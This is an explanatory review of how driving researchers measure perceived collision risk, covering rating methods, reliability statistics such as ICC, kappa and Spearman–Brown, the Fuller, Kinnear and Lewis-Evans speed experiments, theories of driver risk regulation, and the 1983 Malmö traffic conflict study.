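# Measuring perceived collision risk in driving: methods, reliability and use as ground truth

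## What risk ratings measure and how their reliability is calculated

In driving research, perceived risk is how dangerous a person feels or judges a traffic situation to be. Researchers mostly measure it by asking people to rate the danger numerically, either from photographs or videos of roads or during a drive with a researcher in the car. Psychologists use the ratings to study why drivers slow down where they do, since several theories hold that drivers regulate the risk or difficulty they perceive. Road engineers use them to find places where drivers perceive less danger than there is. Developers of automated vehicles also treat the ratings as ground truth, meaning the answers they train or score a model against.

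Objective risk, as distinct from perceived risk, is the actual chance of a crash and the harm it would do. Researchers can't observe it directly for a single moment on a road, so they estimate it from crash counts, road features or measured motion. A rater is anyone who scores the danger, and a scene is what they score, whether a picture, a clip, a stretch of road or a moment in a drive.

### Four things one score can express

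If a car is travelling on a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), 40 metres behind another car that has just braked to 20 metres per second, the gap closes at 10 metres per second. Time to collision is the number of seconds until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Here it is 4 seconds. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) included similar scenes, in which an automated car reacts to hard braking ahead.

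A rater who gives that moment 7 out of 10 could be estimating the chance of a crash, which is probably low, since most drivers will brake within 4 seconds. The rater could also be judging how much harm a crash would do. A stationary lorry 120 metres ahead gives the same 4 seconds, but the car would hit it at 30 metres per second instead of 10. Or the rater may be reporting a feeling of danger, the jolt at the sight of brake lights, which could be stronger for a passenger who can't brake. Some raters will be judging how difficult it is to drive there, which depends on things like rain and the traffic in the next lane.

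Kinnear (2013), in *Tell me how you feel*, a conference talk on how drivers perceive risk, defines three terms. Objective risk is the ratio of unwanted consequences to exposure to situations where they can happen. A subjective risk estimate is a driver's considered judgement of the objective probability of being in a crash. A feeling of risk is the sensation and emotional appraisal that the surroundings produce. Kinnear also describes experiments in which people answered separate questions about task difficulty, feeling of risk and probability of collision for the same film clips.

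Most studies use a single question, and its wording often mixes different meanings of risk. Charlton, Starkey and colleagues (2014), in *What's the Risk?*, asked people how safe or unsafe they felt as the driver, and described the top of the scale as feeling extremely threatened or in immediate danger of a serious accident. That description combines a feeling, a probability and a degree of harm. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) measured perceived risk along four dimensions: reliability, accident risk, performance uncertainty and safety. Two of those seem to be more about the automated car than the road.

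de Winter, Hoogmoed and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting perceived risk of traffic scenes using computer vision*, left the choice of meaning to the rater: "As a driver, how risky would you judge this situation". They contend that a different scale, such as effort, would have produced similar results, though they did not collect one to check. They also point out an ambiguity that arises with video. If the driver in a clip brakes in good time, one viewer may score the scene low because the driver dealt with it, and another may score it high because there was something to deal with. They used photographs for this reason. Photographs have their own cost, which the motorway example makes plain: a still picture shows a car 40 metres ahead and no closing speed.

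### Ways of getting a rating

Researchers have used at least five ways of getting people to express the danger of a scene:

- A slider or numbered scale after a picture or clip. de Winter and colleagues put a slider running from 0 to 10 under each photograph. Five-point and seven-point scales do the same job, and both still appear among the current methods in *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026).
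- A dial, lever or pressure pad that the rater works while the scene unfolds. Charlton and colleagues used a thumbwheel on a steering wheel. They modelled it on the "apprehension meter" of Pelz and Krupat (1974), a lever with SAFE at one end and UNSAFE at the other.
- A key press when the viewer notices a hazard. One press gives a time but no degree, so researchers have to build a score from how many viewers pressed and when.
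- Ranking or paired comparison. Benda and Hoyos (1983) had drivers sort 39 traffic situations by how hazardous they were. In a paired comparison the rater sees two scenes and picks the more dangerous, and the researcher works out an order from many such choices.
- A spoken rating while driving. Kanellaidis and Dimitropoulos (1994) had 34 drivers say a number at the midpoint of each curve on a road in Athens.

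Other procedures are more elaborate. Armsby (1986), in *Road Accident Risk*, compared several kinds of interview with a ranking task and with the repertory grid, a technique from personality psychology in which people rate items on scales they may devise themselves. Only the grid distinguished younger drivers from older ones.

The choice between one score per clip and a continuous trace matters most for a scene like the braking car, where everything happens in a few seconds. He and colleagues argue that a single score cannot distinguish a brief spike of danger from a longer stretch of moderate danger. But a continuous trace may be noisier. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) reviews a simulator study of comfort in which separate ratings on a smartphone were more repeatable and less biased than continuous pressing. This is weak evidence for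 a general rule about risk ratings, because it is a single comparison and it measured comfort. The same paper cites a study in which the peak force of a finger press corresponded well with the risk score people gave afterwards.

### What makes up a rating

Whatever the device, statisticians treat a numerical rating as a sum:

$$\text{rating} = \text{overall mean} + \text{scene effect} + \text{rater leniency} + \text{rater-by-scene disagreement} + \text{noise}$$

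In an invented example, the average rating over all raters and scenes is 4, and raters on average score a braking scene 2 points higher. One rater scores everything 1 point lower than other people do, but adds 1.5 points for brake lights after once being in a rear-end crash. Today the rater also stops the slider half a point short. The recorded score is 4 + 2 − 1 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 6.

ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2024), in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, write the same sum with disagreement and noise merged into one term. They have to, because a rater who sees each scene only once gives no way of telling the two apart. Separating them takes repeats, which is one reason to slip the same picture into a session more than once, as Charlton and colleagues did with one of their photographs.

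Averaging over *k* raters reduces the variance due to disagreement and noise to 1/*k* of what it was. If every rater scores every scene, leniency shifts every scene's average rating by the same amount, so it doesn't change the order of the scenes or the differences between them. It still affects the ratings themselves, so a group of strict raters might give the braking scene a 7 where a lenient group gives it a 5.

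When different raters see different scenes, differences in leniency have some effect on the comparison, because one scene may happen to get stricter raters than another. Online studies often use this design (de Winter and colleagues gave each person a random 100 of 210 pictures). They rely on random assignment and large samples to keep the problem small.

Averaging also discards real differences between raters. The rater who fears brake lights is reporting a real fear. The 1.5 points are error in a study of how dangerous drivers in general find a scene, but a car designed to avoid frightening this particular passenger has to account for them.

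The sum is a simplification. Armsby found that older drivers more often used the ends of the rating scales and younger drivers the middle. A single leniency figure per person can't capture this difference in how widely people spread their ratings, so it is included in the disagreement term.

The rater terms can be as large as the scene term. Ventsislavova, Harrison and Baguley (2025), in *Assessing hazard prediction and risk calibration skills*, had 187 e-scooter riders watch 11 clips and answer on a scale from 1 to 7. In their model the effect of the person had a standard deviation of 0.76 and the effect of the clip 0.69, so who was answering mattered slightly more than what they were looking at. (The question was how likely the rider would be to go ahead, for example through an amber light. It measures willingness to take a risk and only indirectly how dangerous the situation seems.)

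### Statistics of agreement

Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that comes from true differences between the things scored. It ranges from 0, when all the variation is error, to 1, when none of it is. The statistics below estimate reliability or something close to it.

The split-half correlation is the simplest measure of reliability. The researcher randomly divides the raters into two groups, calculates each scene's mean rating in each group, and correlates the two sets of means. A high correlation indicates that a new group of the same size as each half would rank the scenes similarly.

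The intraclass correlation (ICC) is calculated directly from the variances and has two main versions. Suppose one rater gives three scenes 2, 4 and 6, and another gives them 4, 6 and 8. They agree on how the scenes differ but not on the level of risk. The consistency version ignores this constant gap and gives an ICC of 1, while the absolute-agreement version counts it as error and gives 0.67. Ten Hove and colleagues advise choosing between them based on how the ratings will be used. Consistency is suitable for rankings and correlations, and absolute agreement for any comparison with a fixed criterion, such as the rule "slow down whenever the risk is above 6".

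Researchers must also choose whether to report the reliability of a single rater or of the mean of several. The same data can yield a low ICC for a single rater and a high one for the mean, so an ICC is hard to interpret unless its type is reported. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, give widely used labels for ICCs: poor below 0.5, moderate from 0.5 to 0.75, good from 0.75 to 0.9, and excellent above 0.9. They recommend applying the labels to the whole confidence interval, not just the estimate, and say that there are no standard values for acceptable reliability.

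Kappa is for categories, such as "dangerous" and "not dangerous". Raw percentage agreement misleads when one category is rare. A worked example in the teaching chapter *Reliability and measurement error* has two radiologists who each call 5 of 200 X-rays abnormal and never pick the same one. They agree on 190 of the 200, or 95%, and on none of the abnormal ones. Two people tagging dangerous moments in ordinary dashcam footage are in much the same position, since nearly all of it is uneventful. Kappa corrects for this:

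$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance if each rater assigned labels at their usual rate. For the radiologists, $p_e$ is 0.951 and kappa is about −0.03, slightly worse than chance. If half the X-rays had been abnormal, the same 95% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.9. Cohen's kappa handles two raters and Fleiss' kappa handles more. In their basic forms, both count a disagreement between danger levels 1 and 2 the same as one between 1 and 5.

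Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and many types of scale, and it tolerates missing ratings, according to Klaus Krippendorff's guide, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021). For numerical scores, the usual measure of disagreement is the squared difference, so a 4-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a 1-point gap. According to *krippendorffsalpha*, an article on software for computing alpha, this form follows naturally from a model with no separate term for leniency. Differences in leniency between raters therefore lower alpha. The two raters above, whose scores always differ by 2 points, have an alpha of 0.55.

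So the same six numbers have a reliability of 1, 0.67 or 0.55, depending on the statistic. ten Hove and colleagues warn that a researcher who wanted to defend a rating procedure could simply look for the most flattering coefficient. (Cronbach's alpha is something else again, despite the name. It measures consistency across repeated items, such as the several questions of one questionnaire.)

### From one rater to many

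Single raters are usually unreliable and large groups are usually reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula connects the two. If *p* is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the mean of *k* raters is

$$R_k = \frac{k\,p}{1 + (k-1)\,p}$$

The formula follows from the variances. If the scene effect has a variance of 1, and disagreement and noise together have a variance of 4, one rater's reliability is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Averaging ten raters reduces the variance from disagreement and noise to 0.4 but doesn't change the scene variance, so the reliability of the average is 1/(1 + 0.4) = 0.71. The formula gives the same result with *p* = 0.2 and *k* = 10.

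| Raters averaged | One rater's reliability 0.2 | One rater's reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 36 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Adding raters brings quickly diminishing returns. With *p* at 0.2, ten raters give a reliability of 0.71, but 36 are needed for 0.9. The formula assumes that the extra raters come from the same population as the first ones and make their errors independently. Their errors would not be independent if they could see one another's scores.

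One rater's scores correlate with the mean of a very large group at about the square root of *p*, so a *p* of 0.2 gives a correlation of about 0.45. This is why the same study can report both excellent and mediocre agreement. De Winter and colleagues, for example, report agreement of 0.98 between two halves of their crowd and an average of 0.41 between one person and the crowd.

Unreliable ratings also make every correlation with them look weaker than it is. Statisticians call this attenuation:

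$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_x \times R_y}$$

$R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. Suppose perceived risk and the true crash rate of a set of roads correlate at 0.8. If the crash rate were known without error, the observed correlation would be about 0.36 with one rater (reliability 0.2) and 0.68 with ten raters (0.71). Crash counts are also noisy because crashes at any one place are rare. If their reliability were 0.5, the observed correlation with ten raters would be 0.48. A reader could easily take 0.48 as weak evidence that drivers perceive danger correctly, but most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation comes from measurement error.

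Unreliable ratings also lower the correlation between a machine model's predictions and those ratings. De Winter and colleagues list four earlier attempts to predict risk or stress from driving scenes, each with 8 to 14 raters or test drivers, and criticize them for giving little thought to reliability. If a single rater's reliability in such a study were 0.2, the mean of eight raters would have a reliability of 0.67, and even a model that predicted the true scene effect perfectly would correlate with that mean at only 0.82.

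Researchers can estimate the true correlation between two measures by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The result depends on how accurately those reliabilities are estimated. If the reliability estimates are too low, the corrected correlation can exceed 1.

### Reliability depends on which scenes people rate

Because reliability is a share of variance, it rises when the scenes differ more, even if the raters get no better. A researcher could therefore raise it by adding pictures of empty roads. If the error variance stays at 4, as above, but a more varied set of scenes, from empty roads to near-crashes, raises the scene variance to 4, one rater's reliability goes from 0.2 to 0.5 and that of ten raters goes from 0.71 to 0.91.

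Koo and Li note that a low ICC can result from too little variety among the things rated, as well as from poor agreement between raters. They recommend at least 30 varied cases and at least three raters.

The e-scooter clips may be a real example of this. Transport psychologists had judged going ahead to be unsafe in all 11, so the range of risk was narrow. Ventsislavova and colleagues used ordinal logistic regression, in which the variance left over after the person and clip effects is fixed at about 3.29. The clip effect had a standard deviation of 0.69, and therefore a variance of 0.48, which implies a single-rater reliability of roughly 0.48/(0.48 + 3.29), or 0.13. Including clips in which it was safe to proceed would very likely have raised the reliability.

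A reliability figure calculated on one set of scenes therefore does not apply to another. A dataset that mixes car parks with near-crashes can have an ICC of 0.9 while its raters barely agree on which of two hard-braking scenes is riskier. The error in scale points varies less between sets. In the invented example, the standard error is 2 points for one rater's score and 0.63 for the mean of ten raters, in both the narrow and the varied set. The error can still change if people find the new scenes harder to judge.

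### Raters can share a mistake

Validity is the extent to which a rating measures what it is used to measure. It requires reliability, since scores that are mostly noise cannot track anything closely, but high reliability does not establish validity. This is because the scene effect in the rating equation is whatever raters have in common about a scene, including any shared error. If a junction's crash risk warrants a 7 but drivers generally rate it 4, ten raters will average near 4 and a thousand will average very close to 4. If the thousand are split in half, the two halves' averages will be almost identical, even though both are about 3 points too low.

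In the study by Charlton and colleagues, drivers rated the risk at intersections much lower than the engineering risk scores for the same places would warrant. Recruiting more drivers of the same kind would only have measured this discrepancy more precisely. The way researchers present a scene can also lead all raters to make the same error, for example when a photograph hides the fact that the car is almost stationary.

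Whether the 4 is a mistake depends on which of the four meanings the study is meant to measure. As a measure of felt danger it may be valid, because the drivers did feel fairly safe at the junction. As a measure of the chance of a crash it is wrong, but agreement statistics can't detect the error because they only compare raters with one another. Finding it requires an outside measure such as crash records, though these have problems too. Watts and Quimby (1980), whose work Charlton and colleagues review, had drivers rate places along a rural route and found no recorded crashes at the five they rated most dangerous. The drivers may have misjudged those places, or they may have judged them correctly and driven carefully enough there to avoid crashes.

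## Asking about danger, difficulty or the chance of a crash

Fuller, McHugh and Pender (2008) asked people separately about three of those four meanings: how difficult a stretch of road would be to drive, how risky it would feel, and how often they would crash there. In the doctoral thesis *Driving as You Feel*, Kinnear (2009) describes their experiments in detail and repeats them with a larger sample.

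### Three questions about the same road

The researchers filmed a residential street, a country road and a dual carriageway from the driver's position at 30 mph. Each section was about 300 metres long and had no other road users on it. They then altered the footage digitally, so that the same residential street could appear to go by at anything from 20 to 60 mph, in steps of 5 mph. Thirty licensed drivers, 28 of them students, watched each road from the slowest clip to the fastest. After each clip they answered three questions:

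- How difficult would it be to drive this section at this speed, from 1 (extremely easy) to 10 (extremely difficult)?
- How much risk would they experience, from 1 (no risk) to 10 (maximum risk)?
- If they drove it at this speed every day for a month, 30 times in all, how many times would they have an accident or lose control?

Fuller and colleagues found that difficulty rose steadily with speed, as they had expected. They had also expected the crash estimate and the feeling of risk to stay at or near their lowest values until the speed brought the task close to the limit of the driver's ability. The crash estimate fit this prediction, staying at zero up to a speed that differed for each person and then rising. But the feeling of risk was already rising at slow speeds, where the same people still expected no crashes, and it correlated at 0.81 with difficulty.

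A second experiment, with 40 drivers and seven-point scales, gave the same pattern and a correlation of 0.98. These drivers also named a speed they would be comfortable driving. On every road, the average comfortable speed was lower than the speed at which crash estimates rose above zero.

Kinnear showed new clips to 152 people in the Glasgow area: 40 learners, 52 drivers who had held a licence for less than three years, and 60 with more experience. Difficulty and feeling of risk again rose together. At any one speed, people's answers to the two questions correlated at between 0.62 and 0.86. Speed can't have produced these correlations, since everyone was rating the same clip, but part of them could have come from leniency, which affects a person's answers to both questions. Still, people didn't just give the same rating to every question. When Kinnear asked how enjoyable the drive would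 be, ratings for the residential road rose with speed until around 35 to 45 mph and then fell.

Kinnear asked participants how many out of 100 drivers of the same age and experience would lose control. This time, the average estimate rose gradually with speed, with no obvious threshold. Individual participants' estimates first rose at an average of 43 mph on the residential road and 83 mph on the dual carriageway, but Kinnear could work out a threshold for only 82 and 58 of the 152 participants, respectively.

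Kinnear concludes that the earlier threshold did not replicate, but this conclusion may be too strong. If each person's estimate jumps at a different speed, the average will rise gradually even though no individual's does. Some of the people whose answers never changed could also have had thresholds above the speed of the fastest clip.

Whether answers differed with driving experience also depended on the question. Learners, newer drivers and experienced drivers gave similar ratings of difficulty and feeling of risk, but experienced drivers gave lower estimates of loss of control.

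### The same test in a driving simulator

Lewis-Evans and Rothengatter (2009) worried that showing speeds from slowest to fastest had produced the steady rise. A viewer who sees each clip go slightly faster than the last may feel that each answer should be higher too. They therefore repeated the test with the speeds in random order, as reported in a chapter of *Testing Models of Driver Behaviour* (Lewis-Evans, 2012).

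The participants were 47 students at the University of Groningen, who sat in a mock-up car with a 210-degree view and a covered speedometer. The simulator showed a residential road at 20 to 100 km/h and a dual carriageway at 80 to 160 km/h, in steps of 10 km/h. The students only watched in one task and steered in the other, where the simulator fixed the speed except on one run per road, when they could drive as fast as they liked. They rated difficulty, feeling of risk, effort and comfort from 1 to 7, and estimated how many crashes there would be in 60 drives.

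The feeling of risk no longer rose from the lowest speeds. It stayed flat up to about 50 km/h on the residential road and about 110 km/h on the dual carriageway, and so did difficulty. Below these speeds, the average risk rating was between 1 and 2, where 1 meant "no risk", so many of the students reported no feeling of risk at all. The table shows the share of the variation in answers that speed accounted for in the steering task.

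| Question | Residential, 20–40 km/h | Residential, 50 km/h and above | Dual carriageway, 80–100 km/h | Dual carriageway, 110–160 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Feeling of risk | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Own loss of control | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Similar drivers' loss of control | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

Difficulty, feeling of risk and effort still correlated with one another at 0.81 to 0.91. So both sets of experiments found that difficulty and feeling of risk are related, but they disagree about whether either changes at low speeds.

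The students' chosen speeds averaged 58 km/h on the residential road and 117 km/h on the dual carriageway. Their ratings mostly stayed low up to the chosen speed and rose at higher speeds. The exception was feeling of risk on the residential road, which rose slightly as speed approached the chosen level, dipped there, and then rose more steeply.

A later experiment in the same thesis varied following distance instead. Forty people drove at 50 km/h between 0.5 and 4 seconds behind another car. Their ratings of risk and difficulty were low or nil at the long gaps and began to rise noticeably when the gap shortened to about 2 seconds.

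### Why the curves might differ

The order of the clips is the most obvious explanation, but the evidence against it is mixed. Kinnear briefly mentions an apparently unpublished replication by Lynn (2006) in which randomising the speeds made little difference, and Fuller told Lewis-Evans that other orders had given the same rising lines in the original study. Kinnear varied the order of the roads and of the questions and found no significant effect, but kept the speeds ascending. Lewis-Evans and Rothengatter randomised the speeds but also replaced film with a simulator, so their result can't isolate the effect of order either.

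Differences in the range of speeds probably explain some of the disagreement. Kinnear's slowest dual-carriageway clip showed 60 mph (97 km/h). In the simulator, ratings stayed flat from 80 to about 110 km/h, so most of the flat part was below the speed of that clip. The residential clips are a better test because they started at 20 mph (32 km/h). If the simulator result holds for film, ratings of the first two or three should have been flat. None of these experiments varied only the range of speeds, which would directly test whether people stretch the scale to fit the speeds they are shown.

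The seven-point scale could also have missed small differences. A person who feels almost no risk at 20 km/h and very slightly more at 40 km/h has to answer 1 both times. Lewis-Evans concedes that the scales may have been too coarse to detect such differences, though similar scales showed a steady rise in the earlier studies. When the students only watched the residential road, their feeling of risk rose a little between 20 and 40 km/h, but the rise just missed statistical significance.

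Lewis-Evans adds that even above the threshold, ratings followed speed less closely than in the original study, where speed explained 98% of the variation. That comparison is doubtful because the simulator regressions used individual answers (the statistics imply 282, from 47 people at six speeds), while 98% is hard to reach without averaging the answers, which smooths out differences between people.

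The wording of the question also affected the estimates. Lewis-Evans and Rothengatter asked the students about their own crashes and those of 60 drivers like them, and the estimates for the other drivers rose above zero at lower speeds. Lewis-Evans attributes this to people's tendency to think they drive better than their peers, and suggests that it might explain why Kinnear, who asked only about others, found no clear threshold.

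Kinnear had chosen that wording after a pilot with ten people. They weren't sure what would count as an "accident" on a road with no other cars, and all of them struggled to say how many drives it would take to lose control once. (Researchers have since run rewording tests on an AI model as well.)

### A rating is not a probability

A rough calculation shows how far these scales are from real crash rates. According to an older British figure that Kinnear quotes from Maycock and Forsyth (1997), one in five new drivers has a crash in the first year. The newer drivers in Kinnear's own sample had driven 3,787 miles on average in the previous twelve months. At an assumed average of 30 mph, that is 126 hours, or about 45,000 stretches of ten seconds. The chance of a crash in any one of them is then

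$$\frac{0.2}{45{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{225{,}000}$$

The two figures come from different groups of drivers, and the result could easily be several times too high or too low. It would be lower for experienced drivers, who crash less.

Someone who watches ten seconds of ordinary driving and rates it 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 means something like "more dangerous than most of the clips so far". If the scale instead ran from no chance of a crash at 1 to a certain crash at 7, a 4 would mean 50%. A driver facing that chance every ten seconds would crash about once every 20 seconds, or more than 22,000 times a year, which nobody who gives a 4 believes. A 6 also doesn't mean twice the crash chance of a 3.

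Asking for a number of crashes gives a probability, but the steps between possible answers are far too large. The smallest answer above zero is 1 in 30 in Fuller and colleagues' question and 1 in 100 in Kinnear's. Kinnear's clips lasted 30 seconds, and at the rate above, the chance of a crash in that time is about 1 in 75,000. The smallest nonzero answer to Kinnear's question is therefore more than 700 times too high.

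This could produce a threshold in the answers even if people's estimates have none. If people round to the nearest whole crash, a zero means "less than about 1 in 60". Someone whose private estimate rose smoothly from 1 in 100,000 at 20 mph to 1 in 20 at 60 mph would then answer zero for most of Fuller's clips and one or two for the fastest.

### Three theories of what drivers regulate

The shape of the curves matters because three theories of driving make different predictions about it.

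Näätänen and Summala (1974) proposed zero-risk theory, in which drivers on an ordinary trip feel no risk. They keep to learned safety margins, and a feeling of risk is a warning that they have reached or crossed one. Wilde (1976) proposed risk homeostasis theory, also called target-risk theory, in which drivers accept a certain level of accident risk and adjust their driving whenever the risk they perceive is above or below it. The level they accept depends on what they gain and lose by driving more or less safely.

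Fuller's theory is about difficulty, which depends on how the demands of the road compare with the driver's capability at that moment. Drivers prefer a certain range of difficulty and stay in it mainly by changing speed. At first Fuller treated the feeling of risk much as Näätänen and Summala did, as a warning near the top of the range. After the 2008 experiments, Fuller revised the theory and renamed it risk allostasis theory. In the revised theory, drivers feel risk continuously and use that feeling to judge how difficult the task is.

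Fuller used the crash estimates as evidence against Wilde. He argued that if people prefer speeds at which they expect no crashes, they can hardly be aiming for some accepted chance of one. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a driver with a target of 1 in 200,000 would also have answered zero. A more serious problem for Wilde's theory is explaining how a driver could notice that the chance had risen from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 100,000 and slow down in response.

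The simulator results favour zero-risk theory over Fuller's revised theory. In Fuller's theory, drivers keep their feeling of risk within a preferred range, which requires them to feel a difference in risk between speeds. But the students' ratings at their chosen speed were hardly different from those at lower speeds, so it is unclear what would have stopped them from going slower. Zero-risk theory can explain this because it holds that people speed up for other reasons until they start to feel risk, and most of the students chose a speed just below the point where ratings climbed. Being asked about risk after every run should also have drawn their attention to any faint feeling of it, and many still reported none.

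Fuller replies that feelings of risk can guide a driver "whether consciously or not". Lewis-Evans objects that drivers would then be constantly monitoring a feeling they do not feel. Ratings also could not test the theory then, because people can only rate what they notice. Fuller hasn't specified how wide the preferred range is either, so whenever a driver fails to react to a change, one can say the change was too small to take the driver outside it.

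Researchers also disagree about why difficulty and felt risk correlate so strongly. Summala (2007) suspects that people confuse the two terms when rating them. Lewis-Evans thinks the overlap is real because a difficult task has a high chance of failure, and that chance is part of the risk. As evidence, Lewis-Evans cites the fact that people report risk in a simulator, where a crash hurts nobody. However, those people may have been imagining a real road.

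Whichever theory is right, a flat stretch in such ratings is a problem for anyone who wants to use them as ground truth. The stretch covers much of the driving that people choose to do, and within it the ratings are almost useless for telling which of two moments is safer.

### When difficulty and danger come apart

Groeger and Chapman (1996) found more structure in people's answers than Fuller and colleagues did. According to Charlton and colleagues, 64 participants sat at the wheel of part of a car and watched films of 24 road situations. After each film they answered several questions, including how risky the situation was, how much skill it required and how much control they would have over the danger. Three dimensions underlay the answers: danger, difficulty, and a combination of controllability (how much control drivers would have) and abnormality (how far the situation departed from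 what they would normally expect).

This seems to contradict a correlation of 0.81 or 0.98 between difficulty and risk, but the two studies showed people very different things. Fuller and colleagues changed only the speed, on empty roads, and speed makes a road both harder and more dangerous. Across 24 different situations, difficulty and danger can differ. Squeezing into a tight parking space is difficult and not very dangerous, while driving slowly past a child at the kerb is easy and possibly very dangerous. Even higher speed doesn't always go with higher perceived risk when the roads differ, and among de Winter and colleagues' photographs it went with lower perceived risk. The high correlation therefore doesn't justify using either question in place of the other for traffic in general.

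Groeger and Chapman also warned that ratings of subjective risk are highly unreliable and can be distorted by context. Starkey and Charlton (2020) have since tested one aspect of context, the rater's role, fairly directly in *The role of control in risk perception on rural roads*. They collected ratings from 1 to 10 at the same 13 places in New Zealand from three groups. One group of 13 people drove the route, 10 people rode as passengers with a research assistant driving, and 14 watched video of it in a laboratory. On average, the drivers gave the lowest ratings and the video observers the highest, with the passengers close to the observers.

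Starkey and Charlton attribute much of this gap to control, because people who are driving believe they can deal with whatever happens. The groups were small and contained different people, so some of the gap could come from who was in each group. In an earlier experiment that they review, by Horswill and McKenna (1999), everyone watched the same footage, which removed the difference in what people saw. Half imagined being the driver and half the passenger. The imagined drivers chose speeds about 10 km/h faster than the speed in the film, and the imagined passengers about 6 km/h faster. Participants chose speeds rather than rating risk, but only the instruction differed between the two conditions.

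Within a week, Starkey and Charlton's participants returned to watch clips of the 13 places and could change their ratings. They changed them very little, and the drivers' ratings stayed low even though they were now watching a screen like the observers. This may mean that the screen itself doesn't raise ratings and that having driven the road lowers them. The participants may instead have been anchoring, or staying close to the numbers they had already given. Asking a separate group to rate the footage after driving the road, but without having rated it first, would help to distinguish these explanations.

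## Trained observers scoring near-collisions in Malmö in 1983

Road engineers often want to know how dangerous a junction is, or whether a change has made it safer, but crashes are too rare for them to find out quickly by counting. If a junction averages two injury crashes a year and rebuilding it halves the risk, the chance of a year with at most one injury crash rises from 41% to 74%, assuming crashes happen independently. A good first year is therefore weak evidence that the rebuilding worked. Crash records are also incomplete. Kraay and Oppe (1983), in *Background and Development of the Conflict Method*, estimate that the Netherlands recorded no more than about a third of its crashes, and note that standard records lacked details such as what the drivers did before the crash.

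Traffic conflicts, in which road users would have collided if nobody had braked or swerved, are much more common than collisions. In 1967, Perkins and Harris, at General Motors, published the first systematic method for counting them. By the early 1980s several countries had techniques that defined conflicts and graded their severity differently, and it was unclear whether their results were comparable. Researchers therefore brought teams from eight countries to Malmö, Sweden, in the summer of 1983 to watch the same traffic. *The Malmö Study* (Grayson, Hydén and colleagues, 1984) reports the results.

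### Eight teams at three junctions

The teams watched each of three junctions on three weekdays, for 47.5 hours in total. One junction was in the city centre and had slow traffic and no traffic lights. Another also had no traffic lights, but cars on its main road averaged 45 km/h. The third had traffic lights. Most teams had two or three observers, who stood beside the road and recorded the time of each conflict, the road users involved and a severity grade.

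After each day's work, a group drawn from several teams compared the record sheets with video to work out which teams had recorded the same event. Researchers from the Dutch Institute for Perception later measured speeds and distances from the video for some of the events.

| Team | Basis of the severity grade | Events recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Time to collision when someone starts to brake or swerve; serious below 1.5 seconds | 93 |
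| Finland | The same time limit, with a higher grade for hard braking | 229 |
| Canada | Post-encroachment time; serious below 1.5 seconds | 304 |
| Britain | Time before the possible collision, type of evasive action, how severe it was, and distance left when it ended | 387 |
| France | Overall judgement of the evasive action and its result | 156 |
| Germany | Overall judgement, as above | 243 |
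| United States | Overall judgement, as above | 205 |
| Austria | Overall judgement, as above | 182 |

Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving the place where two paths cross and the other arriving there. Unlike time to collision, it can be measured even when the two were never on a collision course.

Under the Swedish rule, observers estimated a driver's speed and distance from the collision point, which together give the time left before a collision. A driver who starts braking at 10 metres per second, 12 metres before that point, has 1.2 seconds left, so the conflict is serious. *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique* (Laureshyn and Várhelyi, 2018) sets out the current version of the rule for observers, who use a chart that combines this time with speed. A conflict with 1.2 seconds left is more severe at a higher speed, because stopping takes longer and a crash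 would do more harm.

### Many events were recorded by only one or two teams

Together, the teams recorded 973 different events, two of which were slight collisions. The totals in the table add up to 1,799, so on average fewer than two teams recorded each event. Only 111 events, or 11%, appeared in the records of four or more teams.

Some of this was predictable. Several teams noted minor conflicts that they would normally ignore. The French observers were not trained to spot bicycle conflicts, and the Canadian technique was not designed for pedestrians. The single Austrian observer covered only part of each junction at a time, and the German team took a five-minute break every half hour.

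But teams also failed to record events that other teams considered serious. Grayson and colleagues selected 117 events for closer study: the 111 above and six more that at least one team had graded as severe. The Swedish team had not recorded 60 of the 117, and the French team had not recorded 57.

*An International Study on the Calibration of Traffic Conflict Techniques* (Kraay, 1985) compares the Swedish team's records with the video measurements. Only 9% of the conflicts the team recorded had a minimum time to collision above 1.5 seconds, so it raised few false alarms. But it left out about half of the measured events below 1.5 seconds. The Swedish rule may explain some of these omissions, because it uses the time to collision when the driver starts to brake, not the minimum. A driver who starts to brake 2 seconds before a collision may still come within 1.2 seconds of one. The Finnish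 team left out fewer events but recorded more in which the road users were not on a collision course.

Kappa for detection can't be calculated from these records, because nobody counted the encounters that all eight teams ignored.

### How far the grades agreed

Grayson and colleagues used a form of principal components analysis that works with categories to look for a common severity scale. The method assigns a number to each of a team's grades, and to "not recorded", so that the teams' scores agree as closely as possible. The researchers then looked for dimensions that the scores shared.

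One main dimension accounted for 42% of the variation in the rescaled scores. More severe grades generally had higher values on it, so the researchers interpreted it as severity. Each team's scores correlated with this dimension at between 0.52 and 0.77. These correlations are somewhat inflated because each team's scores helped to define the dimension. Even eight unrelated sets of scores would each correlate at about 0.35 with the average of all eight.

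Correlations between pairs of teams averaged 0.33, ranging from 0.11 for France and the United States to 0.53 for Britain and Finland, so any one team was a poor substitute for another. The combined scale was still fairly reliable. If each team is treated as one rater with a reliability of 0.33, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.8 for all eight together.

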